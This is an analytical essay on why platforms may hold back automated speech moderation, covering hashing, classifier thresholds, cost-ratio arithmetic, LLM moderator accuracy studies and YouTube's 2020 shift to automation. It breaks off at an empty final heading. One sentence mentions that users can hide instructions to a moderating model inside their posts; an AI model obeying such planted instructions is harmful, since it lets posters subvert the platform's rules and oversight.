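# Political and Reputational Risk in Automated Speech Moderation, and Why Firms May Avoid It

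## How automated speech moderation works and who reacts to it

Automated speech moderation is the use of software to decide, or help decide, what happens to users' posts and accounts under a platform's rules. Large social networks cannot do without it, since people publish billions of posts a day on Meta's Facebook and Instagram alone, according to the company's *How technology detects violations*. Yet the software could judge far more speech than it does. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The best model caught about two-thirds of the rule-breaking posts, while the system Bluesky uses caught roughly one in eight. Firms have also built moderation systems and then narrowed their use. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *It is not enough to give your moderation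 rules to ChatGPT* that X and Meta both reduced enforcement in the name of free speech. Meta is nevertheless automating more of the remaining work. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June 2026 AI models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle.

A firm holds back when it shelves, weakens, switches off or never builds a moderation tool it could have used. It may do so because it fears a public fight, because the tool makes too many mistakes, costs too much, drives away profitable activity or breaks a law, or because its managers sincerely think people should be able to say more. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside the firm.

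### One post, from upload to appeal

A woman might upload a photo of herself breastfeeding to a platform that bans nudity but makes an exception for breastfeeding. Facebook had a public dispute over such photos in 2009 and 2010. Dave Willner, who helped write the company's earliest content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, recalled the dispute in a 2024 talk published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024).

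The platform first checks whether the photo matches a file it already bans. A program converts the image into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for it in a database. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), distinguishes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA gives similar images similar hashes, so it also finds copies with a new border or lower resolution, but someone can craft an innocent picture whose hash matches that of a banned one. Platforms check text against lists of banned words and links. None of these methods takes account of context, so they treat footage the same way whether a terrorist group posts it as propaganda or a human rights group posts it as evidence of a war crime.

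A new breastfeeding photo matches no known image, so it goes to a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. At Meta, a separate system uses that score to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers, according to the company's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The decision depends on the threshold, the score above which the system acts. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst gives a rule that fits this case, which blocks an image if the model is more than 95% confident that it contains a nipple and more than 80% confident that there is no baby in the picture.

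If the baby is plainly visible, the second condition fails and the photo stays up or goes to review. If a blanket hides the baby, both scores may meet their thresholds, and the software deletes a photo that the rules allow. Action against a post or account that broke no rule is called a wrongful removal, or false positive. A rule-breaking post left up, such as a pornographic picture that scores 93%, is called a missed violation, or false negative. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse.

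Uncertain cases go to a reviewer, which until recently meant a person. People still handle many edge cases and appeals on the big platforms, but the reviewer may now be a large language model (LLM), a general text-trained AI system that can read a written rule and apply it to a post. Platforms also keep allowlists of news outlets, politicians and celebrities whose posts the software may not remove without a further check. In 2019 a Brazilian footballer facing a rape accusation posted private messages and semi-nude images without consent, and they stayed on Instagram for about a day. Reporters later asked whether the removal had been delayed by XCheck, Meta's programme of extra review, which was meant to prevent wrongful removals but had come to look like favouritism.

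Meta sorts its moderation responses into "remove, reduce and inform". Reducing means the post stays up but reaches fewer people, and informing means attaching a label or warning. A platform can also attach crowd-sourced notes, which users write and rate to add context. Account penalties range from a temporary block on some features to permanent suspension, and creators can also lose their share of advertising income.

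The woman can then appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that staff will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that users whose accounts the software had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Both could be true if few appeals reach the final decision.

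### Measuring the errors

Prevalence is the share of all posts that break a rule, or the share of all views that go to such posts. Majumdar and colleagues judged that 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts broke a rule. Two researchers rated each post separately, and a third settled disagreements. Precision is the share of removed posts (on Bluesky, often posts that were only labelled) that broke a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches.

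Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on that sample, meaning that every flag was correct but most violations went unflagged. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the platform's rules in its instructions, reached a recall of 0.67 but a precision of 0.55, so nearly half of what it flagged was innocent by the researchers' reading. The sample contains only 27 violations, so the exact recall figures are uncertain, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance. These results also qualify the claim that platforms leave good tools unused. A firm could choose the more precise system because it would rather miss violations than accuse people wrongly, without considering politics.

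### Why people apply rules badly, and what LLMs changed

Willner argues that moderation is poor because sorting posts is very hard, and that indifference or greed at the top matters less than critics suppose. People have small working memories, so a usable rulebook can run to perhaps five or six pages. Meta's public policies come to about 26,000 words, by the count of Majumdar and colleagues. A reviewer makes around a thousand decisions a day, most of them dull, and gets tired. Reviewers read the rules once or twice, form their own rough version and apply it until a manager objects. A day later, they can't explain why they removed a particular post.

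According to the talk, twelve full-time Facebook employees with a year's experience had to decide, without conferring, which images to report to the US clearing house for child abuse material. They agreed about 40% of the time. On another occasion, Facebook sent nudity review to contractors in India and told them to remove anything else "sexually explicit", and they began removing photos of couples kissing and holding hands.

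These are one practitioner's recollections, and Willner now works at Zentropi, a company that builds AI labelling models. They do not prove that people cannot do the job. The researchers who rated the Bluesky posts applied a short rulebook to a few thousand posts and agreed well with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Volume and working conditions probably cause part of the trouble Willner describes.

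Older automated moderation inherits the problems of human review because engineers train classifiers on reviewers' decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never uses the written policy. It learns whatever separates the posts people marked as violations from the rest. Training takes thousands of examples for each rule, often tens of thousands, and changing a rule requires new labels and new training. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta describe how long labeling can take. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, and expert reviewers then need a couple of months to learn the standard. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several more months and costs at least ten times as much.

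With an LLM, a platform can put the rule itself into the prompt next to the post and ask for a verdict. Staff can then change the rule by editing the text, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes. Willner says that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, agreed with Willner's own decisions more than 90% of the time after a week or two of work on the instructions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct verdicts, and found that a few hundred examples often did as well as tens of thousands used in the conventional way. The wording of the rule matters a good deal. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed definitions and exceptions to bare category names, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human judgement.

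LLMs have not replaced classifiers, mostly because they are slower and cost more. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) notes that a large model can cost cents per decision on platforms that make billions of decisions a day, and that anything slower than about a tenth of a second cannot screen a post before it appears. It adds that moderation "generates no direct revenue", so moderation teams seldom get priority for hardware. It proposes a small model that runs on one consumer graphics card and, in its tests, matches far larger ones. OpenAI's approach is to have a cheap classifier pick out suspicious posts and an LLM examine only those. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat an LLM working from the policy alone.

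Neumann and colleagues object for different reasons: a prompt influences a model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply, users can hide instructions to the model in their posts, and a model cannot be held accountable for its decisions as a human moderator can. They would use LLMs only to assist human decisions.

Making moderation rules easier to change also has a political downside for firms. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* notes that retraining reviewers and classifiers can take months. A firm under pressure from a minister could once truthfully cite that delay, but it has a weaker excuse when it can change a rule by editing a paragraph of text. Willner expects some legislators to try to dictate the prompts outright.

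### Content that people dispute and content they don't

Hardly anyone defends spam, scams or images of child abuse. A known abuse image has no innocent context, so hash matching can detect it quickly and accurately. Meta's (2026) announcement of its new AI enforcement systems focused on scams, terrorism, child exploitation and drugs. People disagree more about hate speech, misinformation and political speech. Feerst writes that even well-meaning civic groups will define hate speech differently, and warns against confusing "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". Software can learn to tell a dog from a muffin because people agree on which is which. Where people disagree, automation produces the same contested outcomes faster and in greater volume.

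In the talk, Willner emphasises engineering more than values. Willner compares arguing about a platform's values to the board of a nuclear plant arguing about the colour of the bike shed, which everyone can have an opinion on, while the hard engineering goes undiscussed. Most people already agree that mothers may post breastfeeding photos, but it is difficult to get a system to recognise these photos.

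I think the cases can be separated by asking whether two people who knew every relevant fact about the post would still disagree. They mostly wouldn't about the breastfeeding photo, so better software makes those complaints go away. But people who know all the facts often still disagree about a harsh joke about a religion, and then a correct decision angers people as surely as a mistake does. In a small example from the Bluesky study, two models with the same rulebook gave the same verdict on most posts, but one often labelled as rude what the other passed as safe, and they cited different clauses in support. Willner partly concedes the point by predicting that people will fight more about values once the sorting improves.

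So most of the risk to a firm lies in disputed content, but people who agree that a kind of content should be removed can still disagree about which items belong to it, as the twelve Facebook employees found. Enforcing an uncontroversial rule can also cause controversy when it affects a prominent account. On October 17, 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of its national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting and then said its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles in bursts. Few people object to blocking that sort of traffic, but critics objected to suspending a protest group's account on the day of its protest.

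### Who reacts, and what they can do

Users can appeal, complain in public or leave. One user has little power over a large firm, so much depends on whether the press reports scattered errors as a pattern. Staff can tell reporters what outsiders cannot see. In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that AI systems were missing nuance and removing posts they shouldn't, and that some review teams had shrunk by half. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their account and Meta's denial. Meta has drawn criticism both for employing human reviewers and for replacing them. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, calls this a no-win situation that Meta created by growing so large.

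Campaigners know that advertisers can withdraw money quickly. After Elon Musk bought X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, published counts showing a rise in slurs on the platform. X sued in 2023, claiming that the group had driven off leading advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars, though as the plaintiff it had reason to give a high figure. A court dismissed the suit in March 2024, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

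Parties and governments can use the law against platforms. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts and favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. The court ordered equal treatment, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day for noncompliance, and federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit. Meta said the problems were technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said it had also been treated unfairly.

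The Brazilian case is an example of political risk, the chance that officials, courts, parties or movements punish a firm for its moderation. X's dispute with the campaigners was about reputational risk, the chance that users, advertisers, staff or the press turn against a firm for its moderation. Campaigners can raise either risk by taking their findings to legislators or to advertisers. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to build a moderation tool. An advertiser who leaves withdraws only its own spending and may come back, whereas a court can dictate how the whole service runs, even when users and advertisers are content.

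## Estimating the errors and choosing when to remove a post

To guess how ministers or advertisers will react to a moderation tool, a firm first needs to estimate the mistakes the tool will make. These depend as much on how rare violations are as on how good the tool is, so a tool that did well in testing can do badly on a live platform where violations are rarer.

### An invented platform

Suppose the users of a platform publish 1 billion posts a day, and 0.1% of them break a rule. That makes 1 million violations and 999 million innocent posts. Real violation rates vary with the platform and the rule. The 2.7% that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky covers a whole rulebook, while Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *HateDay* that hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets on one day in September 2022.

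Tool A has a recall of 95% and removes 0.1% of innocent posts. Each day it catches 950,000 violations, misses 50,000 and wrongly removes 999,000 posts. Its precision is about 49%, so slightly more than half of the posts it removes broke no rule. Tool B has a lower recall of 70% but removes only 0.01% of innocent posts. Each day it misses 300,000 violations and wrongly removes 99,900 posts, for a precision of about 88%.

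Overall accuracy, the share of all posts a tool classifies correctly, barely reflects this difference. Tool A classifies 99.895% of posts correctly, compared with 99.9% for a platform that uses no tool and leaves every post up.

Tool A's precision would be 99.9% on a test set in which half the posts break a rule. Researchers often build tests that way, because random posts contain so few violations. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much such tests overstate precision on real posts. They used average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all possible thresholds. Publicly available hate speech detectors averaged 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on the usual academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Those were 2024 models, and newer ones do better, but any model with fixed error rates is less precise when violations are rarer.

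A firm can measure its wrongful removals with fairly little work. If Tool B's owner has people re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals, it should be able to estimate the tool's precision to within about two percentage points. Missed violations are much harder to count, because only about one in 3,300 of the posts that Tool B leaves up breaks a rule. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of 20,000 tweets from Kenya and found 31 hateful ones. A firm will therefore usually know more about its wrongful removals than about the violations it missed.

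*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a cheaper method. A classifier makes suspicious posts more likely to be sampled, an LLM labels the sample, and a statistical correction for the uneven sampling gives a daily estimate of prevalence with a margin of error. The LLM's mistakes can badly distort this estimate. On the invented platform, an LLM that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent posts would put prevalence at about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The system therefore needs a trusted set of labels to check the LLM against.

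All of this assumes that people can agree on what an error is. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that they often can't, noting that 26 of the US Supreme Court's 43 free speech decisions over two decades drew a dissent. Huang concludes that hard cases need good reasons and fair procedure more than a correct answer. The Bluesky study supports part of this. When two models disagreed about a post, two of the researchers independently judged which model had decided better, and their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, against 0.81 for the original labelling). Error counts are still informative because most posts are easy cases, but they are least informative for the posts that people argue about.

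### Deriving the threshold

A firm can turn its error estimates into a rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that a given post breaks the rules, Cw the cost of a wrongful removal and Cm the cost of a missed violation. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × Cw. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × Cm. Removal is cheaper when

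(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm,

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrongful removal is than a missed violation. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the post comes from the account of a candidate for office, and removing it wrongly would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Conversely, a firm that removes posts only at 95% certainty is acting as though a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as a missed violation.

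The rule changes when a firm can also send a post to a human reviewer. If the ratio is still 4, and a human check costs a fifth as much as a missed violation and is always right, the check is worthwhile when p is between 0.2 and 0.95. Below 0.2, leaving the post up has a lower expected cost than checking it, and above 0.95, removing it does. Without reviewers, the firm has a single threshold of 0.8, so it leaves up some violating posts and removes some acceptable ones that a reviewer would have judged correctly.

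The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A model is calibrated if, among the posts it scores at 0.8, 80% really do break the rule. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests LLM moderators for this by sorting their verdicts into ten confidence bands and comparing each band's average score with how often the model was right. It also warns that cautious models can miss harmful posts. One that raised few false alarms allowed the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur, while two other models flagged it.

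Calibration on one set of posts doesn't carry over to a set with a different share of violations. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test set that is half violations, and it scores a post at 0.8. The odds that the post breaks a rule are 4 to 1. On the invented platform, innocent posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so the odds for the same post become 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. A firm that set its threshold at 0.8 without correcting for this would delete many innocent posts while believing it was being careful.

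### When no tool is the cheaper choice

With no tool, the invented platform misses 1,000,000 violations a day. Tool B cuts the misses to 300,000 but adds 99,900 wrongful removals, so it is better than no tool only if a wrongful removal is less than about 7 times as bad as a missed violation (700,000 divided by 99,900). Tool A's break-even ratio is 0.95, so it is worth running only if removing a permitted post is less bad than missing a violating one, which few firms would accept for political speech.

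A better tool, Tool C, has a recall of 90% and wrongly removes 0.002% of innocent posts, or 19,980 a day. Its break-even point is about 45.

| Cost of a wrongful removal (missed violation = 1) | No tool | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,049,000 | 399,900 | 119,980 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 4,046,000 | 699,600 | 179,920 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,040,000 | 1,299,000 | 299,800 |
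| 99 | 1,000,000 | 98,951,000 | 10,190,100 | 2,078,020 |

At a ratio of 10, a firm that has only Tools A and B should deploy neither, and it could decide this without being cowardly or ideological. If Tool C becomes available and the ratio is still 10, the firm should deploy it. At a ratio of 99, the firm should not deploy even Tool C.

The break-even point is the number of correct removals divided by the number of wrongful ones, so it depends only on precision. Recall determines how much a firm gains past that point.

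One important assumption in this calculation is that the tools have fixed settings. A real firm can usually raise the threshold until the tool removes only near-certain violations. Almost any working tool is then slightly better than none, before counting the cost of building and running it. A complete refusal to automate is therefore harder to explain than a cautious setting.

The firm also weighs errors by the damage to itself, which may be a poor measure of the harm done. A missed threat may seriously harm its target without hurting the platform, unless a reporter picks up the story. If the platform removes an unknown user's harmless post, that user may simply give up. A firm and its critics could therefore agree on every error rate and still want different thresholds.

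Finally, the rule assumes that a correct removal has no cost, but correctly removing disputed content often draws complaints. If those complaints cost the firm Ca, the threshold becomes Cw / (Cw + Cm − Ca), which rises as Ca rises. With a cost ratio of 4 and Ca equal to half the cost of a missed violation, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. Once Ca equals Cm, the threshold reaches 1 and removal never lowers the expected cost, however accurate the tool.

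### How LLMs do on real posts

The LLMs in recent tests are much better than older software at finding violations, but on random posts most of them raise too many false alarms to remove posts without human review. In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 on random posts, so it breaks even when a wrongful removal is about 1.2 times as bad as a miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at 0.31, would be better than no tool only if a wrongful removal were less than half as bad as a miss. The best model with publicly downloadable weights, Gemma 4, had a precision of 0.42.

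The same models score far better on posts already picked out by other means. Majumdar and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, of which the researchers judged 83.7% to be real violations. On these posts, Gemini's precision rose to 0.88 and its recall to 0.97. On unlabelled posts chosen for their similarity to labelled ones, about a third of which were violations, its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.87. An LLM that checks posts flagged by a classifier works under similar conditions, which is a reason to use the two together in addition to the lower cost.

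In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLMs on English text posts from Bluesky. When the human judges agreed that a post was innocent, the models passed it 91% to 100% of the time. On rudeness, the LLMs matched Bluesky's moderators 84% to 91% of the time and the human judges matched one another 83% to 92% of the time, so by that measure the models were as good as people. But a model that passes 99% of innocent posts would still wrongly remove about 10 million a day on the invented platform, ten times as many as Tool A would.

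Neither study is large enough to show whether any LLM is as good as Tool C, which makes one false alarm in 50,000 innocent posts. A test on a thousand random posts will usually record no false alarms for such a tool, or even for one that makes ten times as many. Scores also depend heavily on the task. Selvaganapathy and Nasim, in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, tested LLMs on hate speech that included veiled examples. Models with heavy safety training got 69.0% right and "uncensored" models 64.1%, so removing the safety training did not make the models more accurate.

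Bluesky's deployed system is an example of a cautious setting. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the labels the system applied in 2025 and estimated its precision at 0.837 and its recall at 0.222. Majumdar and colleagues found perfect precision and lower recall, but their sample was small and the lower recall rests on about three posts. The precision of 0.837 is a better guide than theirs because it is based on 1,000 labelled posts. Bluesky seems to trust software more with pornography, which had a median labelling delay of 7.1 seconds, than with rudeness, which it leaves to people and which had a median delay of 8.4 days.

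Human review on that model quickly becomes expensive. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that, with the best public detectors of 2024, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. On the invented platform, that is 100 million posts a day, which would take 100,000 reviewers making a thousand decisions each. Reviewing 1% of tweets would have caught 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries studied.

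### Why a few errors carry most of the cost

Some wrongful removals harm a platform much more than others, though the analysis so far has treated them all alike. A platform can delete an unknown user's holiday photo with almost no consequence to itself, while Instagram's 90-minute suspension of the No Kings coalition made national news.

Suppose 99,890 of Tool B's 99,900 wrongful removals cost the firm 1 each, the same as a missed violation, and the other ten become national stories that cost 100,000 each. The total is about 1.1 million, and those ten posts account for 91% of it. The average cost of a wrongful removal is now 11, above Tool B's break-even point of 7, so the firm does better with no tool. If it could exempt the ten accounts behind those posts, the average would drop to 1, well below the break-even point, and the firm would do better with the tool.

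That arithmetic explains why allowlists for prominent users appeal to firms, and why a firm can lower its average error rate and still end up in more trouble if the remaining errors affect those users. But allowlists also carry political risk, as Meta found with XCheck.

YouTube's figures suggest that few removals can do a firm political harm. In one recent quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos. About 80% of them had ten views or fewer, and only 1.27%, or about 120,000, had more than 10,000 views. Any political harm probably comes mostly from mistakes among those 120,000. A random sample of all removals would include few of them, so a firm has to sample them separately.

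### One model repeats the same mistake

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered. Suppose 10,000 people quote a slur in one week to condemn it. If a hundred reviewers split the posts and each wrongly deletes 1% of their share, about 100 posts disappear, more or less at random. A single model with a 1% chance of misreading that kind of sentence also deletes 100 posts on average, but in practice it deletes either none of them or nearly all 10,000.

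The two have the same expected error rate but very different political consequences. Ten thousand people with similar views would lose posts in the same week, and they could easily find one another. The mistake would look like bias and would be biased in its effect, and a reporter could reproduce it by typing the sentence.

Human mistakes also cluster when reviewers share bad instructions, as they did when Facebook's contractors in India began removing photos of kissing couples. Engineers who find a model's mistake can correct it everywhere at once, but they can also introduce a new one everywhere. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared the model's March and June 2023 releases. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40% and median precision rose from 75% to 83%. A platform relying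 on that model would have started enforcing its rules differently on the day of the update, without anyone there deciding to.

Adding a second model as a check helps only if it makes mistakes on different posts. Of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers judged about 163 to be innocent, and Gemini's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 110 of those too. Many were probably borderline, so the researchers may have misjudged some of them. Even so, a model that repeats two-thirds of Bluesky's apparent errors is far from an independent check.

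Models from different companies disagree more, at least when they aren't given a rulebook. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on about 1.3 million synthetic sentences. The systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a stock hostile phrase, and many added a call to exclude or harm the group. Because only the group changed between versions of a sentence, any difference in score came from how the system treated that group. About 380,000 further sentences were positive or neutral, to test for false alarms.

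The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service. Scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943 for sentences attacking "woke people" and from 0.588 to 0.970 for those attacking Christians. The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about education, class and interest groups. The cut-off for flagging a sentence appeared to be about 0.40 on OpenAI's service and 0.629 on Mistral's.

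The false alarms affected whole groups. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02. Few people will object to this particular error, but Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the group's name regardless of what the sentence said about it, and the same error with a mainstream party or a religion would cause a scandal.

These results should be discounted somewhat. A score of 0.9 from one system and 0.5 from another may reflect different scales more than different judgments. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, so each applied its own, and many definitions leave out "woke people". A platform would supply its own rules. The Bluesky study did this, and the models mostly agreed. The test sentences were also formulaic, and all seven systems are at least a generation old. Still, a platform's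 choice of supplier can determine which groups are protected in borderline cases, and the platform may not notice this until someone publishes a comparison.

### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter. In March 2020, the pandemic led the company to send many of its reviewers home. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube could either limit enforcement to what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more violations up, or let the software act alone, which would lead to more wrongful removals. YouTube chose the second option.

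The company took both missed violations and wrongful removals into account. For violent extremism and child safety, where it thought missed violations were worst, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. To reduce the harm of wrongful removals to creators, it withheld strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, unless a person had reviewed the video or the system's confidence was very high. It also assigned more staff to appeals.

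| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal totals come from YouTube's enforcement report, as cited in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline (2020). According to YouTube's post, removals more than doubled, but an increase from 6.1 million to 11.4 million is slightly less than double. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million for the first quarter, which would match YouTube's claim.

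The success rate in the last row, about half, overstates the share of all removals that were wrong, because people appeal when they think they have a case, and under 3% of removals led to an appeal in either quarter. The 161,000 reinstatements are 1.4% of all removals, which is closer to a minimum. The true error rate lies somewhere between 1.4% and half, and the published figures can't narrow it much. The trend is more informative. The share of removals that people appealed hardly changed while the success rate doubled, so wrongful removals probably became much more common. Creators who received no strike also had less reason to appeal, so the rise may have been larger than it looks.

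By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the machines could not be as precise as people (Tubefilter, 2020). That month two very popular channels, Markiplier and MoistCr1TiKaL, received strikes, and their fans complained until the subject trended on Twitter. YouTube apologised for enforcing its policies too strictly, restored the video and withdrew the strikes. *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June* (2020), in Search Engine Journal, blamed AI moderation for the strikes and added that smaller channels must have suffered too, most of which probably received no apology.

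YouTube kept using automation afterwards. In the quarter with 9.5 million removals, software first flagged about 97% of the videos, slightly more than the 95% that Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported for spring 2020. In another recent quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* shows 369,398 appeals and 46,372 reinstatements, a success rate of about 13%. Better models probably explain part of the fall from 50%. But software flagged nearly all the videos in both periods, so much of the improvement may have come from having people check them.

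## Predicting the criticism when the system fails and when it works

A moderation system can remove a post or leave it up, and either decision can be right or wrong under the platform's rules. All four outcomes upset someone, and a firm that has estimated its error rates can roughly predict who will be upset.

| | Right under the rules | Wrong under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Authors and their political allies call it censorship, or ask who gave a private firm such power. In 2020 Facebook deleted a post in which President Trump played down Covid-19. | Authors, and others who share their views or background, allege bias. In 2021 Arab users accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported Palestinians. |
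| Left up | People who dislike the post, and some politicians, say the rules are too weak. In 2021 a US senator proposed making platforms liable for health misinformation they promote. | The people a post attacks, and officials who speak for them, say the firm ignores its own rules. In 2020 twenty state attorneys general wrote to Facebook about hate speech. |

### Who objects to each outcome

The complaints of 2021 began when fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas. Activists organised a campaign of one-star ratings, and Facebook's score in Google's Play Store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. More than 170 Facebook employees asked the company to address the perceived bias. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 posts from Arab users that Facebook had deleted. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against Facebook's published standards.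 About 60% of them saw no violation, and 71% personally thought the posts needed no moderation.

That 60% is not an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation, because users chose which posts to submit and had little reason to submit ones whose removal they thought was fair. The annotators also came from the community that was complaining and were fairly sympathetic to it. Even so, a sizeable minority of them thought the posts did break the rules, so the campaign was probably contesting some correct removals along with the wrongful ones.

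When a system misses violations, firms face complaints that they remove too little. The attorneys general who wrote to Facebook in 2020 wanted it to do more about several kinds of harmful content, chiefly hate speech, which its rules already banned. Bhagwat (2025) reports in *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* that one of them, Gurbir Grewal of New Jersey, told the *New York Times* that "we always have a variety of legal tools at our disposal". Bhagwat thinks the threat was empty, because the US Constitution protects most hate speech from government restriction. A firm would still have had to take it seriously at the time.

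Other people object because the rules allow a post. Senator Amy Klobuchar's 2021 bill would have exposed platforms to lawsuits over health misinformation that their algorithms promoted, even if the platforms' own rules permitted it. Bhagwat notes that conservative critics instead propose stripping platforms of nearly all their power to choose what they carry.

The Trump case shows that even a correct removal can draw criticism. In October 2020 Trump posted that Covid-19 was "less lethal" than flu. The claim was false, and both Facebook and Twitter had rules against false claims about the virus. Facebook deleted the post and Twitter hid it behind a warning. Trump responded by demanding the repeal of Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Fortune's *The perils of letting social media titans correct misinformation* (2020) describes the deletion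 of politicians' false claims that year as unprecedented. Critics of such a removal can accept that the claim was false and still object that a private company is deciding what a president may tell voters a month before an election. Better software would not answer that objection.

People also disagree about whether a given case shows the system failing or working. In 2016 Facebook deleted the "napalm girl" photograph, a famous Vietnam War picture of a naked nine-year-old running from an attack. The Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* protested on its front page, and Facebook deleted a post of the picture by Norway's prime minister before reversing its decision. Most people remember the removal as a blunder, but it arguably followed the rule as written, because Facebook banned pictures of naked children and made no exception for historic news photographs. On that reading, a system that applied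 the rule more accurately would also have deleted the photo.

A firm can also change a rule after enforcing it. Later in October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about emails said to belong to Joe Biden's son, citing its ban on hacked material, and rewrote the ban within days. Under the new rule the block was a mistake, although nobody had learned anything new about the story.

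Because correct removals also draw complaints, a firm that reduces its mistakes will receive fewer complaints, but the drop may be smaller than it hoped. On the invented platform, Tool B makes 700,000 correct removals a day and 99,900 wrongful ones. If 10% of the users who broke a rule complain, and 70% of those who didn't, the firm receives about 70,000 complaints from each group. Tool C cuts wrongful removals by 80% but makes 900,000 correct ones, so total complaints fall by only about a quarter, from roughly 140,000 to 104,000, and 87% of them now come from users who broke a rule.

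Those complaint rates are made up, but people who break rules often believe they haven't. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed users whose tweets Twitter had recently judged hateful, abusive or encouraging of self-harm. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else. Only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone.

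### Unequal effects under neutral rules

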